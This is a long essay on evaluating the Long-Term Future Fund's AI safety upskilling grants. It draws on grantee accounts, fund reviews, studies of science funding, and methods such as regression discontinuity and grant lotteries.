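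He described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than the 48% in his own table and closer to the share by money. He was partly disappointed, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that, without the six unknowns, the grants split almost evenly between better than expected, as expected and worse than expected, which would suggest the managers had realistic expectations of the grants.

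These readings are compatible because the ratings don't measure how much good a grant did. Sempere rated each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. One commenter noted that Sempere's figures would be consistent with a single grant producing 99% of the total benefit. A funder that practises hits-based giving needs to know whether there was such a grant, but the ratings had no category for an enormous success.

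Only two of Sempere's individual assessments are public. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. The nine videos Miles made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before it, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, and that this was still uncertain. So even a grant in the top category might have had little effect on the risks the fund aimed to reduce.

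### One upskilling grant out of 23

The study contains very little about upskilling. When a reader asked which types of grant had done well, Sempere replied that there had been only one upskilling grant. That grant's rating isn't public. Sempere shared the full version of the study with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful, but he decided not to publish it. He thought a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and that some of his judgments were probably speculative enough to be wrong.

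Sempere found that recipients who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better than the others. This suggested to him a model in which people work on something for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. Upskilling grants mostly pay people before they can show much, so if the pattern holds, training grants should fail more often than research grants. Sempere said the model had tradeoffs, and an obvious one is that people without savings can't work for free. He also noticed that researchers who did less well seemed to have had vaguer plans, but admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because it hadn't worked.

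The then head of EA Funds welcomed the study and wondered about paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers rated highly enough, regardless of its findings. At that price, a dozen more studies would have cost $24,000, less than the average narrow training grant of 2022–23.

### The evaluation that the fund promised

In 2023 a reader asked the LTFF what share of people with upskilling grants were doing impactful work in the area several years later. The fund had nothing public to share, but its "lightweight" internal checks suggested that the grants were often pretty useful. It was working on retrospective evaluations of upskilling grants in particular and hoped to have figures to share in a few months. It was trying to bring in outside groups for most of this work to reduce bias, though these groups would probably have ties to effective altruism.

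The fund also said it had little long-term data because it had been making these grants for only one or two years. The reader replied that the first one seemed to date from early 2019. The fund accepted the correction, said it had meant that it had been making them in large numbers only that long, and promised to tell the evaluation team about the early ones. There were few early grants, but the fund could already have found out what their recipients were doing four years later. Another reader wanted to know the success rate because it would affect how often they recommended this path.

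The subject came up again about a year later, in the argument over the unfinished video game. One commenter in *Review of past grants* had looked into the fund's parent organization, EA Funds, for a criticism contest in 2022 and reported that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its grants after they ended. When someone mentioned Sempere's study, the commenter was pleased to learn of it but thought two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the overall picture. A manager said they were "quite sad" about the lack of public retrospectives, and that better ones would be among their top priorities if they had more time.

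A manager said the fund had by then commissioned some evaluation work but was "unhappy with the results". The manager thought that finding a better approach should be a priority for the next half-year. The manager's mention of "better solutions" suggests that the problem was the quality of the work, but donors can't rule out that the managers disliked its conclusions, because the work isn't public.

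The manager also listed areas worth evaluating, including technical safety research, AI governance, biosecurity, communications and field-building (bringing people into a field and supporting them). Upskilling grants, which the fund had singled out in 2023, no longer had their own category. They could have come under field-building or technical research, but a category-wide average might then have hidden how the upskilling grants did.

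No evaluation of the upskilling grants seems to have come out before the LTFF closed in August 2026, and Parikh doesn't mention one in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When EA Funds announced the successor, it called the LTFF "highly impactful" and said that many great organisations, projects and people had received their first funding from it. That is probably true, but donors can't tell from it how many other recipients achieved little.

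*A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the fund's December 2024 case to donors, presents helping talented people move into work on existential risk as one of several functions that the field needed and few other organisations provided. A donor could accept this argument that somebody should be paying for career changes without knowing how many recipients had made the move or how well the LTFF had chosen them.

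### Fourteen out of eighteen

A commenter in an online discussion of "bycatch" (people who want to work in a field but can't find a useful place in it) looked up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. At least 14 were doing work that the commenter considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risk. They couldn't quickly find out what the other four were doing.

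This is better evidence about training than Sempere's study, because it covers people at the start of their careers and tracks where they ended up. If the answers are right, at least 78% of the group stayed in or near the field, which would be surprising if these grants mostly paid for a few months of reading. The result also fits the fund's impression from its internal checks.

But the exercise took no more than 20 minutes, or about a minute per person, and the commenter didn't explain how they had picked the 18. Even with a random sample from a much larger group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. "Relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risk" is also broad enough to include someone who studied interpretability and then took a job organising conferences. And some of the 18 may never have had an upskilling grant, because an early-career grant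 might pay for research or a degree instead.

The commenter took the result as moderate evidence against the bycatch worry, but didn't think it should change other people's minds much. Someone replied that LTFF recipients were the most persistent and accomplished applicants, and so the least likely to end up as bycatch. This is a strong objection to using the figure as evidence that the grants worked. People persistent enough to win a grant would often have entered the field without one, and finding out how often would require a comparison with similar people who weren't funded.

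### What Giving What We Can looked at

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* assessed the LTFF as a whole and rated it one of the two top options for reducing catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can decided to send the LTFF half the budget of its own fund in that area. Its published reasons were that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and that donors had no clearly better alternative. It also thought the LTFF should record its reasons for grants in more detail and reply to applicants faster.

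All of those reasons concern how the fund chose its grants or how it compared with other places to give. They can help a donor decide where to send money this year, but they could all be true even if most of the fund's upskilling recipients had gone back to their old jobs.

Giving What We Can had little chance to find out what recipients went on to do. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Spending all of that time on the 327 grants from 2022–23 would have allowed about 15 minutes for each. Its staff also had limited access to information, partly because the LTFF wasn't set up for outside evaluation. They disclosed conflicts of interest and a lack of direct expertise.

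*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), the companion report on the other top-rated fund, is more informative about checking results. It assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, which made fewer and larger grants than the LTFF and spent more time on each. For one grant from several years earlier, Longview's staff had written down specific forecasts of what the recipient would achieve and described what failure might look like. Longview hadn't fully checked those forecasts, but Townsend did so using public information and found that the recipient had done at least as well as predicted.

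Forecasts were an optional part of Longview's investigations, and it checked them only when considering a renewal, much as the LTFF relied on people reapplying. Townsend thought the LTFF had more room than Longview to improve its processes, but found no good reason to think that an extra dollar would do more good at either fund. The LTFF was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would have funded. That counts in favour of its small grants to individuals, since money has no effect if another funder would have provided it.

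One donor later said the recommendation had led them to think the LTFF was about as well vetted as GiveWell. Townsend, who by then had left Giving What We Can, replied that its aim was to help donors do the most good given their view of the world, which might mean recommending a fund with weaker evaluations than GiveWell's. This policy is sensible for a donor who is very worried about AI, but it means the top rating is not good evidence that the LTFF's training grants worked.

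Giving What We Can once listed a second look at the LTFF among its next priorities, but when it announced its plans after the closure, it still referred to a single evaluation of the fund. It had approached eight possible evaluators and funds in this area for 2026, and only one was available and ready for assessment.

### A software engineer's two years

The most detailed public evidence about an LTFF upskilling grant comes from a recipient, Jay Bailey, who wrote about his grant twice. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, from 2022, Bailey described himself as a software engineer with three and a half years of experience, a degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, and almost no background in machine learning. He gave the fund figures for 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor salary, and it paid him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing. He would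 have had to think about accepting 50%, so the size of the stipend probably affected whether he studied full-time.

Bailey had planned about 25 hours a week of concentrated work and managed about 20 hours a week of work in total. Over five months he completed a first course in linear algebra, reproduced several algorithms that train AI systems by trial and error, and built from scratch a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He also wrote an explanation of one algorithm that a training course called ARENA later used as teaching material. He rated his calculus as poor. He thought all this would have taken him much longer without the grant.

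Bailey felt guilty about working twenty hours a week, half the usual amount, but reminded himself that results mattered more than hours. He achieved a lot, but might have scored poorly on a test of hours worked, like the one a commenter proposed during the video game argument.

He was then accepted by MATS, and he credited this partly to changing his plan halfway through. He had intended to keep studying reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but switched to transformers when he saw that language models were becoming more important. His application had allowed for this by reserving time for a subfield to be chosen later. He might not have been accepted if he had been required to follow his original reading list.

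One grant recipient didn't count his time at MATS towards the grant because MATS paid its own stipend. He estimated that he still owed the fund six to eight weeks of study, and planned to do it afterwards or pay the money back.

The first post strongly supports the case for upskilling grants, but the second is more mixed. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, from 2023, Bailey wrote that he hadn't got much done at MATS, partly because the projects weren't ready when he arrived. He also thought he should have aimed to do good research in a particular subfield. Instead, he had focused on getting into MATS and applied to mentors who seemed likely to take him.

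Bailey turned down a mentor who worked on evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, because he didn't think governments or companies would pay attention to the results. About two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he moved from evaluations towards interpretability. He applied to MATS again but fell behind a younger teammate during a two-week research trial and gave up. He concluded he wasn't suited to interpretability research, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do it.

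Bailey joined Joseph Bloom's project on decision transformers, which the LTFF had also funded. He struggled until the two agreed that he would take on engineering tasks that Bloom didn't have time for. Towards the end of 2023, Bailey applied for jobs in evaluations, which governments and companies were now taking seriously, and the British government's new AI safety task force hired him.

A funder checking on Bailey would have reached very different conclusions depending on the date.

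| Date of the check | What the funder would have found | Likely verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2022 | A place at MATS | Success |
| March 2023 | Little research to show for MATS | Doubtful |
| Mid-2023 | Funded for interpretability research that didn't suit him | Failure |
| End of 2023 | A job at the government task force | Success |

The first verdict is the most worrying for funders, because entry to a research programme is one of the most natural ways to measure whether an upskilling grant worked. A funder using that measure would have recorded a success when Bailey was, by his own account, aiming at the wrong thing. The third verdict would also have been wrong if the funder had stopped following up at that point. Checks one and two years after the grant would have caught both mistakes.

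It's hard to say how much the grant contributed to the job. Bailey wrote that he relied on his software engineering skills, which he had before the grant, and on his experience with language models, which he gained during the grant and at MATS. He probably couldn't have got into MATS without the study, and he met Bloom through an office that MATS encouraged its participants to visit. But an experienced engineer already halfway through a spare-time machine-learning course might have found another route, perhaps a year or two later. Bailey claimed "a very good shot" at succeeding in 2024, but didn't claim to have succeeded yet.

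### His rule for giving up

In the comments on the second post, Bailey said his rule, loosely, was to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed to get funded twice. He recommended having a rule like this, as long as it allowed for a few failures.

This is a real failure condition, which most of the public grant summaries lack. However, it applies to Bailey's career and doesn't test whether the original grant was worth the money. It also leaves much of the decision to funders. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023. At that rate, an applicant with average odds who applied twice would have had a 39% chance of being rejected both times. At the 19.3% acceptance rate of the following eleven months, the chance would have been 65%. Whether someone following this rule stayed or left could therefore depend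 on how much money the fund had.

A rule like this works best if funders look closely at what the applicant has already done. If they keep approving grants because the applicant is still learning, the rule never takes effect.

### Why the failures are harder to find

A commenter thanked Bailey for his honesty, because readers usually see the good papers and never hear about the experiments that failed. Bailey replied that this was the main reason he wrote the post. He wanted people whose plans had gone wrong to compare themselves with him and see that they were probably still okay.

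Still, it is an account of failures by someone who eventually got the job. Bailey wrote the first post partly because at least three people had asked him about his grant, and the second because readers of the first kept contacting him. Newcomers ask these questions of people who have made it into the field. Someone who studied for six months, found no work and went back to their old employer is asked less often, and may not want potential employers to read about it online.

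A small difference in recipients' willingness to write about their grants can make the grants look much more successful than they were. Suppose half of 100 grants work, and one in ten of the successful recipients writes about the experience, compared with one in 50 of the others. There would be five public accounts of success and one of failure, so a reader would think that 83% of the grants had worked.

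Funders and critics add to the imbalance, mostly for decent reasons. Some grantees asked the LTFF not to report publicly on their grants, and Sempere kept his grant-by-grant ratings private. The critic who exposed the missing video game didn't describe the other disappointing cases they had found. A manager asked for a list of those cases to compare with the fund's internal progress reports, and thought that if the two differed greatly, the fund should explain its grants better. The comparison could also have shown the managers where they had been too generous.

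As a result, the known failures are mostly anonymous. They include the six disappointing grants in Sempere's table, one of which may be the upskilling grant, and the invented computer scientist whose earlier training grant led to no substantial results. This isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

Some successes are also missing from the public record. A few of the recipients who left no trace online had done work they never published, and someone who joins a government team or a company's security department may not be able to talk about it. One manager said that the fund's notable advocacy grants were, "very unfortunately", private. More failures than successes are probably missing, but nobody outside the fund can say how many more.

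### Why alumni figures from training programmes don't settle it

Organised training programmes can find out what their participants went on to do much more easily than grantmaking funds can. They have a list of participants who all finished at about the same time, staff who know them personally, and a reason to stay in touch, because good results attract applicants and donors. A fund with several hundred scattered recipients must first work out which of them received grants for upskilling.

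A programme's reported results depend on who answers its survey. If 50 of 100 alumni reply and 40 of those work in AI safety, the programme can truthfully report a placement rate of 80% among respondents. The share among all 100 could be from 40% to 90%. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as those who did, it would be 60%. A placement rate is therefore hard to use without the response rate.

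Even if a perfect survey showed that 80% of a programme's alumni worked in the field, a funder couldn't assume the same rate for people who study alone. MATS participants had already beaten strong competition for their places. Bailey's cohort included at least three doctoral students from top-20 universities, and people like that would often do well whatever they spent six months doing.

Participants also get help that a stipend doesn't provide. At MATS, Bailey had an experienced mentor who chose the projects, colleagues who worked on the same problems, and introductions that led to his next position. During his solo study, he arranged some of this help himself by paying for tutors in mathematics and machine learning and asking people at the labs where he hoped to work to comment on his plan. Their comments saved him from spending months on mathematics he didn't need yet. Recipients who spent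 the whole grant alone with textbooks would have had a worse chance than Bailey, so his results may overstate how well they did.

Placement rates for upskilling grants and training programmes are also hard to compare, because many people study alone in order to get into a programme. For example, 100 people might receive upskilling grants, and the best 20 might win places in a programme. If 16 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80 later find work in the field, the grants have a placement rate of 26% across all 100 recipients, while the programme reports 80% for the 20 it admitted.

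Adding up different funders' successes can also overstate the total, because several funders may count the same person. The LTFF could count Bailey's job as a result of his upskilling grant, MATS could count him among its alumni, and whoever paid for his six months of interpretability work could count him too. Each could reasonably claim to have helped, but the field gained only one engineer with money from all three. Dividing a single grant by a single job would therefore greatly understate the cost of his career change.

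## How the effect of a training grant could be measured

A high placement rate isn't enough to show that training grants worked, because funders try to pick people who will do well. If they choose well, recipients will find placements more often than other applicants even when the money makes no difference. A funder also needs an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done and learned without the grant. Nobody can observe this for any one person, so evaluators usually compare recipients with rejected applicants who closely resembled them.

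Suppose a fund gives $40,000 each to 100 people, and 60 of them find a placement. The price of a placement depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Placement rate without a grant | Additional placements | Cost per additional placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the fund claims every placement) | Treated as 0% | 60 | $66,667 |
| All rejected applicants | 30% | 30 | $133,333 |
| Similar rejected applicants | 50% | 10 | $400,000 |

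The grants and the 60 placements are the same in every row. Rejected applicants as a whole are a poor comparison because many of them had weaker records to begin with. Among recipients, 60% found placements, compared with 50% of similar applicants, so the fund made ten grants for each placement that wouldn't have happened anyway. At $40,000 per grant, each of those additional placements cost $40,000 ÷ (0.60 − 0.50) = $400,000.

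That may still be worth paying. If a year of extra work is worth $50,000, as in the earlier example about how long skills stay useful, the person would have to work in the field for eight years to cover it. But the cost depends heavily on the rate for similar applicants. It falls to $267,000 if the true rate is 45% and doubles to $800,000 if it is 55%. Chance adds further uncertainty. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the grants could have cost $170,000 per additional placement or led to no additional placements.

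Selection can account for much of a training grant's apparent benefit. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, studied 27,580 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research. Of those who won a fellowship, 25.6% later received an NIH research grant, compared with 12.6% of the rest. Matching winners to unsuccessful applicants with similar review scores and backgrounds reduced the gap from 13 percentage points to between 4.0 and 6.3, so more than half of it came from differences between the applicants. One stricter version of the matching gave a gap of only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

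Comparing recipients with their own past doesn't solve the problem, since people early in their careers usually improve anyway. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that publications grew no more among Russian grant winners than among rejected applicants. Pooling these results with those from medical grant competitions in four other countries gave a small positive effect, which the paper attributes to the "maturation" of scientists who were already publishing a lot. A software engineer who has taught herself linear algebra in the evenings is likewise already improving before she receives any funding.

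### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

If a funder scores its applicants and pays everyone above a fixed line, chance does some of the work of an experiment. An applicant who scores 2.51 is hardly different from one who scores 2.49, but with a line at 2.50 only the first gets the money. Regression discontinuity, the standard method for using such cutoffs, estimates how far the outcome jumps at the line:

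placement = a + b × funded + c × (score − cutoff) + d × funded × (score − cutoff) + error

Placement is 1 if the person found a placement and 0 otherwise, and "funded" is 1 for people above the cutoff. The terms with c and d allow placement to rise with the score, at a different rate on each side of the cutoff, because better applicants tend to find placements more often. The jump at the cutoff, b, is the estimated effect of the grant. If the placement rate rises steadily to 48% just below the cutoff and is 56% just above it, b is 8 percentage points.

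The method assumes that placement would have risen smoothly through the cutoff if nobody had received a grant. This is reasonable when reviewers can't control which side of the cutoff a particular applicant falls on. Researchers can partly check the assumption by counting scores, since an unusual number just above the cutoff suggests that someone raised the scores of favoured applicants. They can also compare the two groups' records from before the decision. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, did both for young scientists who applied to the NIH for research grants. They found no significant excess of scores just above the cutoff, and no significant difference in any of 11 characteristics, including earlier publications and the standing of the applicant's institution.

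Funders often make exceptions, and the method can allow for some of them. Suppose crossing the line raises the chance of funding from 10% to 85%, and the placement rate rises by 6 percentage points. Dividing 6 by 0.75, the increase in the chance of funding, gives an effect of 8 points for the people whose funding depended on the line. This "fuzzy" version also assumes that which side of the line people fall on affects them only through the money. If rejection also discourages people, the estimate includes that harm as well as the benefit of the grant. The review *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* found that studies using fuzzy estimates rarely discussed the extra assumptions thoroughly.

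A cutoff with too many exceptions is no longer a real cutoff. About one in eight NIH fellowship decisions departed from the order of the scores, and in some rounds one in five did. Staff told Heggeness and colleagues in interviews that they also weighed the institute's scientific priorities and the quality of the training on offer. Heggeness and colleagues concluded that regression discontinuity wasn't valid for these fellowships, so they used matching. But matching can only balance characteristics that were recorded. If staff favoured applicants for a good reason that was never recorded, the estimated effect of the fellowship will include whatever difference that reason made.

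Even if a funder applies a cutoff strictly, comparing applicants just above and just below it measures the grant's effect only for people near the cutoff. An outstanding applicant might gain less from a grant because they would have succeeded anyway, or more because they make better use of the time it funds.

### What these comparisons have found for young scientists

Most studies of science funding find that an early grant helps people keep competing for later funding. Estimates of the size of this effect vary, and few studies find that the grant improves the research.

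*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) is the study closest to a training grant, and one of the more favourable. It used all applications for NIH postdoctoral training grants from 1980 to 2000 and estimated that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Regression discontinuity and ordinary regression gave similar results. Heggeness and colleagues object that Jacob and Lefgren set their cutoffs by institute and year, when the institutes made decisions in several rounds a year and often departed from the scores. They still estimate that fellowships raised the share of fellows who went on to win a major independent research grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points. At their rough cost of $120,000 for a two-year fellowship, each additional winner cost between $2.6 million and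 $4.6 million. By comparison, $400,000 for an additional placement looks less extravagant, although leading a laboratory is a much rarer outcome than finding a first job.

Dutch early-career grants offer a much cleaner cutoff, because every winner scored higher than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers in competitions among recent PhDs for grants of €250,000.

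| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

After eight years the narrow winners had also collected about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. Yet publications, citations and a combined index of the two showed no jump at the cutoff. Winning an early grant seems to have changed people's careers but had no measurable effect on their research. Part of the funding gap arose because narrow losers stopped applying, even though they hadn't left academia or the country. But among those who did apply, about 44% of the winners succeeded and only 25% of the losers, so this doesn't explain the whole gap. Bol and colleagues suggest that the earlier award itself may have impressed reviewers, or that the money gave winners time to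 write better proposals.

Wang and colleagues compared 561 young scientists who narrowly won a large NIH research grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of leaving the NIH system permanently by 12.6 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of papers over the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% for the winners. To test whether rejection had simply driven out the weaker scientists, Wang and colleagues removed winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, and they concluded that failure had probably made some scientists stronger.

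Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both analyses on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* reports that 26% of people with an early grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those without one. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants. The remaining gap was far smaller than the 16 points in the Netherlands. It came mainly from winners applying again more often, and reviewers didn't give them better scores.

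Traag and colleagues were more sceptical about the benefits of failure. Rejected scientists near the funding line had more highly cited work than winners only if the comparison left out everyone who never reapplied. If rejected people reapply mainly when their research is going well, while winners reapply regardless, the rejected group will look better even if nobody learned from failure. Removing weak winners from the comparison doesn't fully correct for this. When they looked ten years ahead instead of five, the advantage disappeared at every funder.

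A study of upskilling grants would have the same problem if it looked only at people who stayed in AI safety. If unfunded people stay only when they are unusually good, funded people will look worse on average, even if the grants helped them. A fair comparison has to include everyone who applied, even those who went back to their old jobs.

In the most recent study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed 814 people who reached the last stage of a British Medical Research Council competition between 2006 and 2016, 408 of whom won an award. They weighted the winners and non-winners to match on age, earlier funding, publications and other characteristics. Winners brought in more research money afterwards, but overall they didn't publish more or get more citations. Women who won did get more citations than women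 who didn't, and in interviews they stressed the value of protected time and good maternity policies.

Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award somewhere else. This makes sense for comparing an award with no award, but those 45 were probably among the strongest rejected applicants, so leaving them out may make the grants look more effective than they were. A donor to a particular fund also needs a different comparison, because the donor wants to know what would happen without that fund, including whether other funders would step in.

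### From laboratories to people studying alone

Everyone in these studies had a doctorate or an equivalent degree, and most had the support of an institution. An NIH fellow needs a host laboratory and a sponsor who acts as a mentor, and reviewers assess both. Unsuccessful applicants often have mentors too, since many take postdoctoral jobs paid from a senior scientist's grant. The comparisons therefore mostly measure what their own funding adds for people who already have guidance, and provide almost no evidence about the effect of funding people who have none.

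An upskilling grant could have a larger effect on a solo learner than a fellowship has on a biologist. A rejected postdoc usually carries on doing science under some other arrangement, but a software engineer who doesn't get a grant may have to keep their job and study at weekends, and may never try AI safety work without six free months. The effect could also be smaller, because the money comes without colleagues, feedback or a reputable institution, and $27,000 buys much less than €250,000.

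In the Dutch results, winners' careers improved with no sign of better research, perhaps because the award impressed people. Listing a grant from a well-known AI safety fund on a CV might likewise help someone get into a training programme, whatever they had learned, so placement rates could rise without any gain in skill. Giving funded and unfunded applicants the same practical task after six months would help to separate gains in skill from the effect of prestige.

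These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to upskilling grants, but the estimates for scientists range from about 2 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that anyone planning a study of these grants should be prepared for an effect well below 20 points.

### How many people it takes

Small effects need large groups. For a randomised trial, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

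n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the placement rate with a grant, q is the rate without one, and m is the average of the two. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For rates of 50% and 30%, the formula gives 93 people in each group.

A cutoff study needs more people than a randomized trial because it has to separate the jump in outcomes at the cutoff from the general tendency of higher scorers to do better. It needs about four times as many if scores are evenly spread and the analysis fits a straight line on each side of the cutoff.

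| Placement with a grant | Placement without | Each group in a randomised trial | Each side of a cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30% | 93 | About 370 |
| 60% | 50% | About 390 | About 1,550 |
| 55% | 50% | About 1,570 | About 6,300 |

Exceptions to the cutoff increase the required sample size further. If crossing the cutoff changes the chance of funding by only 75 percentage points, the required sample rises from 370 to about 660.

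The LTFF's published lists from January 2022 to March 2024 contain only 73 training grants, even under the broad rule. Comparing the recipients with about 150 similar rejected applicants would be just enough to detect a 20-point effect, if the two groups really were alike. The sample is far too small to detect a 10-point effect, or to run a proper cutoff study on training grants alone.

### What the LTFF's records could still show

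A cutoff study could use the LTFF's scores to compare applicants just above the funding bar with those just below it. But the managers knew where the bar was, so one who wanted to fund someone had a reason to enter 2.6 instead of 2.4. If the records showed 60 applications just above the bar and 20 just below it, the two groups probably weren't comparable. The investigator's first score, entered before colleagues added theirs, might be a little safer to use.

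The rise in the funding bar from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 allows a second comparison. An application that scored 2.3 would normally have been funded in September but not the following January. Conditions had also changed by January, because FTX had collapsed and ChatGPT had made AI a much more popular subject. Applicants who scored above 2.5 can help correct for this, since the fund paid them in both periods. Suppose the placement rate fell from 50% to 38% for people who scored between 2.0 and 2.5, and from 62% to 58% for people who scored higher. The change in conditions would explain 4 of the 12 percentage points, leaving 8 for the grants. This only works if a score of 2.3 meant the same thing before and after the bar rose.

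The hold in the summer of 2023 is the most promising of the three. The fund had just under $1 million in reserve at the start of July, about a month's spending, and it paused roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its usual standard. The managers had scored the applications already in the queue without knowing where this new cutoff would fall, so they couldn't have raised a score to get someone over it. Applicants just below the cutoff had met the usual standard and missed out, at least for a while, because the fund was short of money.

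The fund's chair expected to make several of the held grants once the fundraising was over. Open Philanthropy had offered to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million, and a note on *EA Funds organisational update* records that donors had used up the offer by 21 December 2023. So for some applicants the hold was probably just a delay. An evaluator should still compare everyone above the line with everyone below it, regardless of who was eventually paid, and then adjust for the late payments. If the fund later paid 40% of the held grants and the placement rates differed by 6 percentage points, the estimated effect would be 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 percentage points. Comparing only the people who were never paid would be a mistake, because the fund presumably funded the applicants it preferred first.

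Waiting may itself have done some harm. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 complained of hearing nothing for four months, despite sending two emails. An applicant left without a reply might take another job, and the comparison would then count the effect of poor communication as a benefit of the grants.

The bigger problem is the small sample. At about 250 grants a year, six months of the hold would have caught around 50 grants, of which perhaps five to eight would have been for training. The hold could therefore have detected a large effect across all the fund's grants to individuals, but it would have provided almost no evidence about training grants in particular.

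The fund's closure doesn't prevent any of this. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* announced that the LTFF would continue inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the centre probably holds the old scores and decisions. The Transformative AI Fund's team works there too and would have an obvious use for the results. Outsiders would need the centre's cooperation. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* makes clear that applicants who agreed to share their applications did so with other funders in mind, and they may not want researchers to read them.

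Traag and colleagues dealt with a similar privacy problem by having each funder run the same program on its own records and share only totals and averages. The centre could do the same. Its staff could look up every applicant from the peak year, March 2022 to March 2023, using the same public sources for funded and unfunded applicants. A survey would be worse, because funded applicants are more likely to answer. Checking the 878 applications at 15 minutes each would take about 220 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $22,000, which is less than the average narrow training grant. Those applicants have now had more than three years to establish themselves.

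### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

A funder could better measure the effect of future grants by holding a lottery. It would fund the clearly strong applicants and reject the clearly weak ones as usual, then choose at random among the rest. With 40 borderline training applicants every three months and money for 20 of them, it would have 100 people in each of the funded and unfunded groups after five rounds, enough to detect a 20-percentage-point effect. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 20 rounds, or five years, unless several funders pooled their results. The grants themselves would cost nothing extra, because the funder would have spent that money on borderline applicants anyway.

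Chance already plays a large part in decisions near the funding bar, although many people dislike letting it decide somebody's career. Under the LTFF's system, the outcome could depend on which manager picked up the application or whether it arrived before or after November 2022. Traag and colleagues recommend considering randomisation among borderline applicants, partly because it might weaken the reputational boost from winning. That would also make the results easier to interpret, because an award known to come from a draw carries less prestige, so more of any benefit must come from the time and money.

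A draw might also be less discouraging for applicants who miss out. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good candidates don't give up. Being told that they were good enough but lost the draw is more encouraging than an unexplained rejection.

Fund managers could fairly object that a lottery doesn't use what they know about the applicants. Suppose a grant raises the chance of placement by 12 points for the better half of the borderline group and by 8 points for the other half. Managers who could tell the halves apart would get 2.4 additional placements from 20 grants, while a lottery would get 2.0. Over five rounds the funder would lose two placements, which is a real loss at $400,000 each. If the managers can't tell the halves apart, the lottery loses no placements. A compromise is to give the applicants they prefer a 70% chance and the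 others a 30% chance, and adjust for the unequal odds in the analysis.

Hits-based funders have a more fundamental objection, because a lottery measures the average effect of a grant and they care about rare successes. If a grant raised the chance of an outstanding career from 1% to 2%, a lottery would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference. The applicants most likely to have such careers would also score above the borderline band, so they wouldn't enter the lottery. A disappointing result would therefore be a good reason to stop funding borderline learners, but not the best ones.

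Applicants can also turn to other funders now. If half of the applicants who didn't get a grant were funded by BlueDot or Coefficient Giving instead, the two groups would be more alike and the measured effect would shrink. A donor deciding whether to support this one fund should use that smaller estimate, but it would be too low for someone asking whether paid study works at all. They would need to record who found money elsewhere.

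Competition for places, by contrast, inflates the estimate. If two borderline applicants want the same place in a programme and the one who wins the grant lottery gets it, the results show one placement with a grant and none without. The grant appears fully effective, even though the programme would have filled the place anyway.

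## Conditions a funder could attach, and what they cost

Measuring the average effect of training grants would take years, but a funder can change the terms of its next grant straight away. Funders already attach conditions to grants, though mostly to grants for projects rather than study. Each condition takes staff time, costs money or causes the recipient stress.

### Payment in stages

A funder can pay part of a grant at the start and the rest once the recipient has met criteria agreed in advance. The Ontario Trillium Foundation holds back some of the money until its staff have approved the final report, according to its page *What happens during your grant?*. The LTFF also sometimes paid in stages, but not for the $100,000 video game that never appeared. Parikh said in 2024 that stages might have been a good idea in that case, and that the fund would probably tie payments to concrete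 criteria if it made a similar grant.

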